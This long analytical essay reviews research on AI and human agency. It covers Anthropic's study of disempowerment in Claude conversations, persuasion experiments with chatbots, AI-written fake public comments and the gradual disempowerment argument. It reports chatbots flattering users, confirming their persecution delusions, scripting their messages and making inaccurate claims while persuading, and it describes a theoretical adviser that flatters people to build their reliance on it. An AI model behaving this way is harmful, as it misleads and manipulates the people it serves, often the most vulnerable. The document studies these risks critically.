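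Potential for disempowerment also rose with the severity of each amplifying factor. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people most likely to receive poor guidance are often those least able to question it.

### From a rare event to 76,000 a day

Even low rates can produce many cases on a large service. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. At a rate of about 0.3%, roughly 300,000 a day would involve severe user vulnerability.

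These are counts of conversations, not people. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had one a day would have this chance of at least one severe case in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^365 ≈ 24%

But the risk is surely not spread evenly. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may return to the subject every evening, while thousands of other users never have such a conversation. The 76,000 could be mostly different people each day or largely the same people, in which case fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously. The study can't distinguish the two because it looks at each conversation separately. The estimate also applies Claude's rates to a much larger service whose model and users may be quite different.

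### Agreement on request

When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them and offered technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built more elaborate theories on its replies. The next most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know, most often what was going on in another person's mind.

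When making value judgements, Claude typically judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote complete scripts for users to act on. Some users asked for romantic messages dozens of times in one conversation, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

Users usually asked for these potentially disempowering responses. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because people also voluntarily delegate their judgement to Claude, and Claude complies.

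A less sycophantic chatbot need not be colder. For example, it can tell a frightened man that his fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that his neighbours have bugged the house. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports tests of several models in conversations with deluded users and in matched conversations with users who were distressed but not deluded. Among open-source models, 73–81% of the emotionally validating replies to deluded users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28–38% of those to users who were only distressed. Sustained acceptance of the user's premise explained the unsafe replies better than warmth did.

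Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million, they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs, and most of these people still held them. In another 0.018%, about 270, they found signs that people had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

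The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, since people who regret taking advice often don't return to report it. This is reasonable, but the rates could also be too high. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the classifier that detects realised harm.

### The increase during 2025

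Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers tracked trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise began, but a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the rise took months. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Riskier topics became more common, but that can't be the whole explanation because rates rose within those topics too. Among the amplifying factors, signs of vulnerability increased most. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started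 rating their conversations.

Better models could have produced the increase by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month and 30 have moderate or severe potential. If the next model makes fewer coding errors and users submit 200 fewer complaints, the same 30 conversations make up 3.75% of the total instead of 3%. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which fits this explanation. The researchers also drew the same number of conversations from each full month, so their data can't show whether the absolute number of such conversations grew.

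### Short-term approval as a training signal

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three kinds and across topics. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, as one would expect if they regretted it. It stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs, but people can't report being misled while they still believe what they were told.

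Sharma and colleagues also report low approval where value judgements had actually become distorted, but this result is less reliable because they could not find any confirmed examples to test that part of the classifier.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer bad guidance. Users rate a whole conversation, so a woman may approve of Claude's help with a difficult letter and overlook its remarks about her sister. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies.

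Even so, the result matters because developers train chatbots on human approval. They commonly collect people's judgements of different replies, train a "preference model" to predict which reply people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well on that model. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, labels that reward affirmation teach a model to treat supporting someone and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing.

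To see whether this happens in practice, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations meant to elicit a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share of the selected replies should have grown with the size of the sets, but it hardly rose or fell.

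Training a chatbot on raw thumbs-up ratings would probably push it towards telling people what they want to hear. This preference model doesn't push much in that direction, but it doesn't correct the problem either. Developers also train on material derived from written principles, so approval is only one influence on how a chatbot behaves.

Some of the test cases are unconvincing, however. In one, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies the researchers compare tell him to eat and then return to the report. The one they classify as disempowering phrases this as an order and scores 0.838, while the other adds that he knows his situation best and scores −0.139. Being told to have lunch does not seem to reduce his control over his life. The researchers acknowledge that their automated grader sometimes distinguished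 between replies with identical advice because of such a phrase.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how an adviser rewarded for approval could gain from making people rely on it. In simplified notation:

reliance next round = (1 − δ) × reliance now + η × (1 − reliance now)

Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, δ is how quickly it fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it up. If δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance of 20% grows to 27% after one round and levels off at about 67%. Flattering someone to build reliance benefits the adviser later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes flattery in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen.

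In Oberman's model, resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, though it doesn't undo influence the adviser has already had. This gives developers a reason to be cautious about long-term memory, but Oberman has no data on real chatbots, and training may never produce the strategy that is best in theory.

### How reliable the ratings are

To validate Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable for such a subjective task, but it isn't enough to establish the rate of something this rare.

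A severe rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Opus wrongly rated as severe 1% of the other 109,000 or so conversations it examined, that would be about 1,090 false cases, nearly the whole total. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. The first filter's errors lower the estimate, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The vivid summaries suggest that many of the severe cases are real, but an AI model also wrote the summaries, and the researchers found that they weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

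Authority projection was the only scale on which severe cases outnumbered moderate ones, by about two to one. The second most common role that people gave Claude was servant. These users ordered Claude to call them "Master", although the scale was meant to detect people treating Claude as an authority over them.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used its own model to rate the conversations. The company has a commercial interest in low numbers, although it published unflattering findings on approval and on the rise over time. Claude may also miss overconfidence in answers it would have given itself. The paper, *Who's in Charge?*, appeared as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, but outside reviewers can't check ratings of private conversations. The researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so another AI company could repeat the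 study on its own data, though none appears to have done so as of late 2026.

Anthropic (2026) has since allowed teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to run studies with the same analysis tool. None repeated the disempowerment study. The Stanford team found that over half of conversations involved tasks with serious consequences, but that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of all conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool's results can change with how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations.

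Outside evidence shows more clearly that the behaviour exists than how common it is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. The logs came from conversations that had already gone wrong, so this figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark for such behaviour, includes a reply from xAI's Grok 4 to a user who had realised that one of his memories was false. Grok told him the memory was an "energetic implant" from outside the shared timeline.

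Anthropic recommends teaching users to notice when they are ceding their judgement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a direct reply to the study, matches an existing teaching framework to the study's three kinds of distortion. The author concedes making the match after reading the study, and reports no test of whether the lessons work. The experiments in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) give some reason to doubt that they do. Researchers displayed a banner throughout a chat, and one version warned that the AI was sycophantic and could affect relationships and well-being. The labels changed how people saw the AI and reduced their dependence on it, but did not reduce its influence on them.

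### Deference and lost skill

Sharma and colleagues regard deference as disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions the person would disown. They don't regard it as disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

They take the same view of lost skills. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go. She is disempowered only if she needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. By this test, doctors who become worse at detecting tumours without AI may well be disempowered, because they need that skill to notice when the software is wrong.

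This sensibly avoids treating every division of labour as a loss, but it makes whether someone has lost power depend on how things turn out. Oberman's approach leads to a different conclusion about a driver who gradually stops checking an assistant's directions and after a year can't reconstruct the route alone. Her goals haven't changed and she still arrives, but Oberman counts her habit of never overruling the assistant as a loss of power, because he defines power as what a person can secure whatever the adviser tells her. His definition follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers people unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. The disagreement matters in practice because a company can change its chatbot overnight, and a user who has depended safely on the old version may not be able to manage without it.

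The argument about deference also does not fit well with the study's own measurements. The rating scale for actions counts a case as severe when a user hands many decisions to Claude, whether or not the results suit the user. The figures for distorted actions therefore probably include people who delegate happily and wisely, which is another reason not to treat disempowerment potential as actual harm.

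### Human–AI teams

Individual distortions could also affect institutions. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If these teams are faster or more capable, they will win much of the economically and culturally important work. If what they produce systematically departs from the values that people working alone would express, that work will drift away from human values even though a person is still involved in all of it. This would be one early route to gradual disempowerment.

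The argument depends on the word "systematically". Suppose 500 residents ask an AI to draft their comments on the forest. If it overstates some objections and understates others, the errors may roughly cancel and the council still learns what the town thinks. But if it softens every objection a little, the council will think the town hardly minds. Human ghostwriters have biases too, but they are less likely to share the same bias, whereas millions of people may use the same model. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and co-authors in which an opinionated writing assistant shifted the views people expressed in their writing.

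The study's data offer little support for this kind of spread. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was rare in conversations about topics close to paid work, at about 1.2% for business and finance and under 1% for education and careers. Law and government were higher, at about 3%. But the study was poorly suited to finding a shared bias, because a rater who reads one transcript at a time can't notice a slight slant that recurs in 10,000 memos. To detect one, researchers would have to compare many documents that people wrote with the same assistant with documents that similar people wrote alone.

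## Experiments on AI and political opinion

Deliberate persuasion by AI is easier to study than a slight bias across thousands of AI-drafted documents, which would be hard to detect, because an experimenter can tell a chatbot which side to argue for and compare people's opinions before and after the conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debating champions and professional fundraisers and found that the AI systems changed people's views more.

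However, several things must happen before a large shift on a survey scale changes an election, and researchers have tested some of these steps far more than others.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

The four experiments, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, they rated a position on UK policy on scales from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software chose the partner at random and didn't reveal whether it was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

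The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6 points smaller. In a follow-up experiment, 43 debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They were still less persuasive than the AI. When the researchers capped the AI's message length and speed at the debaters' levels, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

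| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI slowed to human pace | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Nineteen canvassers from a UK fundraising firm came next, shifting opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI. They had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

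In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Claude persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who did.

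Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easier than giving one's own money. The 22,583 people who donated to Save the Children through AppcoUK gave an average of about £36. The canvassers also had to type, and none of the experiments covered speech or in-person meetings, where a human may have an advantage. The persuader and participant were always strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or family doctor.

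The chat software stopped people from pasting text at all, and from typing while they waited for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. The precaution was sensible, but it slowed the humans down, and success turned out to depend on speed. A campaign worker who could paste prepared paragraphs might have done better.

### Why the models were persuasive

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number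 of claims, and a persuader who makes many may simply seem better informed.

An earlier study provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted opinion less than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to personal details about the user, a common fear in debates about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average.

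A model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among a dozen or more candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, level with GPT-4o's August 2024 version. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive model without permission from any large AI company.

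Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring messages to the individual. In their experiments, an interactive exchange was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but in the study of 19 models, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. The 19-model study was larger and had more power to detect a gap of about 3 points, although differences in the models or the issues could also explain the conflicting results.

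### Accuracy

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In the study of 19 models, a fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all the conditions they tested.

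False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. The inaccurate claims more likely appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes runs out of solid ones and adds weaker ones.

In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could not tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

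The accuracy of a chatbot's claims matters more for agency than the size of its effect on opinion. A voter who changes her mind after learning something true about housing policy has lost no agency, even if she learned it from a chatbot. But if three in ten of the chatbot's claims are wrong and she can't tell which, whoever set it up has partly made up her mind for her.

### How long the effects lasted

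A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the study of 19 models retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, researchers again surveyed 2,782 participants from the contest with the debaters, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

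Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a year, but it could still influence an election because a campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before the vote. People may also talk to the same assistant hundreds of times, and no one has tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

### From a survey scale to an election

The experiments closest to a real election measured support for candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among the more than 2,300 US participants, the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade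 voters*, a commentary published with the study, report that about a third of this effect remained a month later. By comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The effects on stated vote choice were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Canadians who talked to the AI that favoured Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the AI that favoured his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Because the two AIs pushed people in opposite directions, this gap overstates the effect of a single chatbot. Carney's support rose by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. Americans may have moved less because they had probably already heard so much about Trump and Harris.

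Here too, the AI was less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. Its effect on the vote for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. This difference in accuracy could favor one side even if both parties used the same model, although it isn't clear which.

These results are based on how participants said they would vote that day, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). To change the outcome of an election, a campaign also has to reach voters, get them to talk, withstand the other side's messages, and rely on them to remember and turn up. The table applies these steps to a district of a million voters. The percentages are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

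| Step | Assumed share | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation to chat | 20% | 200,000 |
| Agree to a ten-minute conversation | 5% | 10,000 |
| Change their intended vote | 5% | 500 |
| Still hold the new view on polling day | one third | 167 |
| Are not won back by the other side | half | 83 |
| Turn out to vote | 70% | 58 |

If all 58 voters switched from the rival candidate, the margin would change by 116 votes. A campaign could win many more votes by choosing its targets well, but doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would add only another 58 voters.

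In a second scenario, half of the million voters already use the same assistant every week, and it leans slightly towards one candidate. If this shifts only 1% of them, and regular use sustains the shift until polling day, 5,000 people change their intended vote. At 70% turnout, that is 3,500 votes. This assistant is one-fifth as persuasive per person as the first chatbot but has sixty times the effect, because nobody has to be persuaded to use it.

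None of these experiments measured any of the steps in a real campaign. Researchers know most about the immediate shift in opinion and how long it lasts, but only among paid participants. They know least about whether voters would be willing to talk to an AI in the first place. In the study of 19 models, people chatted for an average of nine minutes, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. This suggests that they found the conversation interesting, but they had signed up for a survey and had fewer distractions than they would in everyday life. Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns contain many competing messages and voters can ignore a source they dislike.

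The evidence on turnout comes entirely from what people said they would do. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, and the result for Harris supporters was similar. The effect came mainly from people who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant average effect. Researchers could find out whether AI conversations change turnout by offering them to randomly chosen voters and checking public voting records, a method they have long used to study human canvassers.

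Changing people's opinions and getting them to act also seem to be different tasks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who had chatted with a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

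The researchers found correlations of only 0.05 and 0.18 between effects on opinion and effects on signing. These figures are very imprecise because one experiment had 15 versions and the other had 8. By a standard approximation, the second is compatible with values from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a real connection could exist. Even so, the results make it risky to infer votes from opinion scales. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported it. This suggests that chatbots might influence elections more by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents.

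Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes Willer's work on AI-written political messages. Willer doesn't think such small effects would by themselves "destabilize society". He is more concerned that messages that reinforce existing beliefs could deepen polarisation. His judgement is reasonable for single campaign messages, but less convincing for an assistant that millions of people also consult about other things.

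The companies behind such assistants would have an advantage even if every campaign could use them equally. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, which is a form of control over the options people see. In all the main experiments, researchers told the model which side to take, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant that leans one way without instructions.

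### AI as mediator and source of information

AI can also help people govern themselves. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built a system that mediates between people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes a private opinion on a political question. The system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of untrained human mediators 56% of the time, and views within the groups were closer together afterwards.

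Since 50% would mean no preference, the margin is modest, and trained human mediators might have done better than the system. People may also like a statement because it is vague. It is more promising that members can object and see the draft change, which the targets of a persuasive chatbot can't do. But the organiser still chooses the question, and a developer could train the AI mediator to favour certain compromises.

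Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during divisive political chats. People could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public. The assistant helped people listen to each other better without changing their positions on policy.

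Chatbots can also inform voters. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as their own internet searches did. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes a tool to answer voters' questions about primary candidates, because information about them is often hard to find. The tool uses written instructions to limit bias and made-up information. However, instructing models to supply more facts made some of them less reliable, which is a reason for caution.

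A chatbot could therefore inform or mislead voters, depending on what it replaces. One that is right 80% of the time may leave a voter better informed if she would otherwise have watched a misleading advert, but probably not if she would have read a careful newspaper article.

### The cost of taking part

AI also reduces the effort needed to participate in politics, which can affect self-government even if nobody changes their mind. Officials often treat effort as a sign of concern. If 200 residents each spend an evening writing to a council about a forest, the council learns that 200 people care a good deal. When a chatbot can write such a letter in a minute, the letters might come from 200 people who clicked a button, or from one consultant working for a builder.

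Fake public comments predate AI chatbots. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but AI can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments on the change. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments he had submitted.

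In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students' emails. The experiment shows that officials can't easily recognise AI-written letters, even from models far weaker than today's, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits this or whether it has changed a decision.

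In the petition experiments, signatures rose by almost 20 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The signatures were genuine, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed every step. But if only one of two campaigns uses chatbots to collect signatures, its petition will look more popular even if the public supports both equally.

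Easier participation also has benefits. A night-shift worker or someone who struggles to write in English can now use AI to send the council a clear objection, and a small charity can make its case without hiring a professional. A rule that treated AI-assisted letters as suspect would harm them most, since wealthier people can pay a lawyer to write their letters.

Officials could check identities, which would stop one person from posing as 200 but would deter some residents who fear reprisals. They could also survey a random sample of residents, so that the number of letters no longer mattered. The council would then learn what the town thinks about the forest, provided it still had reason to care. But a survey would do little for the three households whose wells the building work might contaminate, and who would have said so in a letter.

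## The gradual disempowerment argument

Governments need a reason to act on what people want. Elections give them one, and so does their need for people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), the paper that gave the idea its name, argues that AI could remove that need, and that people could then gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with four others, later worked on the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

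### The premises

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how far a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to whole economies and governments as well as to AI models. They make six core claims and discuss competition separately. With competition included as a premise, the argument is:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because they need human labour and participation.
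2. AI can eventually replace people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people and penalises those that don't.
4. As institutions depend less on people, people lose their means of steering them. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence over one institution weakens people's influence over the others.

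Conclusion: people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI system rebels.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so it need not involve a loss of control in the usual sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly, to include humanity's loss of control through many local decisions to delegate, each often rational in itself. This wider kind of loss needs different remedies, because an off-switch helps with a system that does not follow instructions but not with one that everybody wants to keep running.

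The conclusion is also stronger than a claim that people will depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that imports all its oil depends heavily on foreign suppliers, but it can still govern itself and build power stations that run on something else.

### Explicit and implicit control

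People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also have implicit control because institutions would stop working without people. Even in a country without elections, a general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether the troops will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

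Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI takes over her work, she loses her wage, her influence as a customer and her power to strike.

Companies may not want to replace their workers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a fictional firm called Hammer Co., whose chief executive has known the workers' families for years. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers don't care who makes their hammers, so Hammer Co. has to buy robots too or close.

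Kulveit and colleagues describe three further pressures. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, but training a human expert takes years. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but mostly not to AI systems. People also stop developing skills they expect machines to take over. If students abandon translation because they expect AI to do it, there will be fewer translators even if the AI turns out not to be good enough.

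The hammer example is persuasive because nobody can tell who made a hammer. It applies less well to a nursery or a funeral, where many customers would pay more to deal with a person. But competition also affects who makes decisions. A company whose managers review every choice of supplier may lose money through the delay if a rival lets AI choose within seconds, even when the company's customers like dealing with humans.

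Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, these variants have all needed human hosts. A recipe spreads because it feeds people, while an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community loses out to others. This limits how harmful a belief can be and still survive. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, ideas could spread without benefiting any human. Teachers and critics, who exercise explicit control over culture, would also have less time to respond.

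Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, even a model from a different company would behave like Sydney. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, which makes it hard to say when it has drifted away from their interests. For example, a generation's preference for AI companions could be a loss or just a difference in taste.

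States depend on people for money, force and administration. Most governments rely on taxing their citizens, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens educated and productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials and judges use discretion in applying the law. AI could take over much of this work and improve surveillance, so a government would need less cooperation from people and could suppress more dissent. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Governments would also face a version of Hammer Co.'s problem, because a country that kept people in charge of its defences might fear a neighbour whose AI systems could act faster.

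*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI could make authoritarian rulers less secure. These rulers govern through threats and loyalty, neither of which works on an AI agent, and they would have more redundant and disaffected citizens to deal with. This objection is good if AI systems are unreliable, but much weaker if developers learn to build obedient ones. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even with obedient systems.

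### How losses spread

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections between institutions can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could spend its profits on lobbying against regulation, earn more as a result and lobby harder. The human–AI teams that Sharma and colleagues describe could begin the drift while people still have jobs.

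An attempt to prevent disempowerment in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose AI does most paid work and the government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income. People then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economy now serves people only as long as the state chooses to make it do so. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens likewise gains power over what they read.

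But connections between institutions can spread corrections as well as harm. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, and smoking fell. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on harm spreading more easily than its remedies. They expect this because companies, governments and individuals all have something to gain in the short term from using more AI. Health ministries and insurers, by contrast, had good reasons to oppose the tobacco industry.

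### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The table illustrates both with hypothetical figures.

| | Before | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
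|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All other income | 40 | 240 | 240 |
| Price of necessities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Necessities that wages can buy | 60 | 60 | 30 |

In the relative case, output rises from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages stay at 60, so workers can buy as much as before, but companies would have more to gain from serving whoever receives the other 240. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses have also bid up the prices of land and energy, so the same wages buy half as much food and housing.

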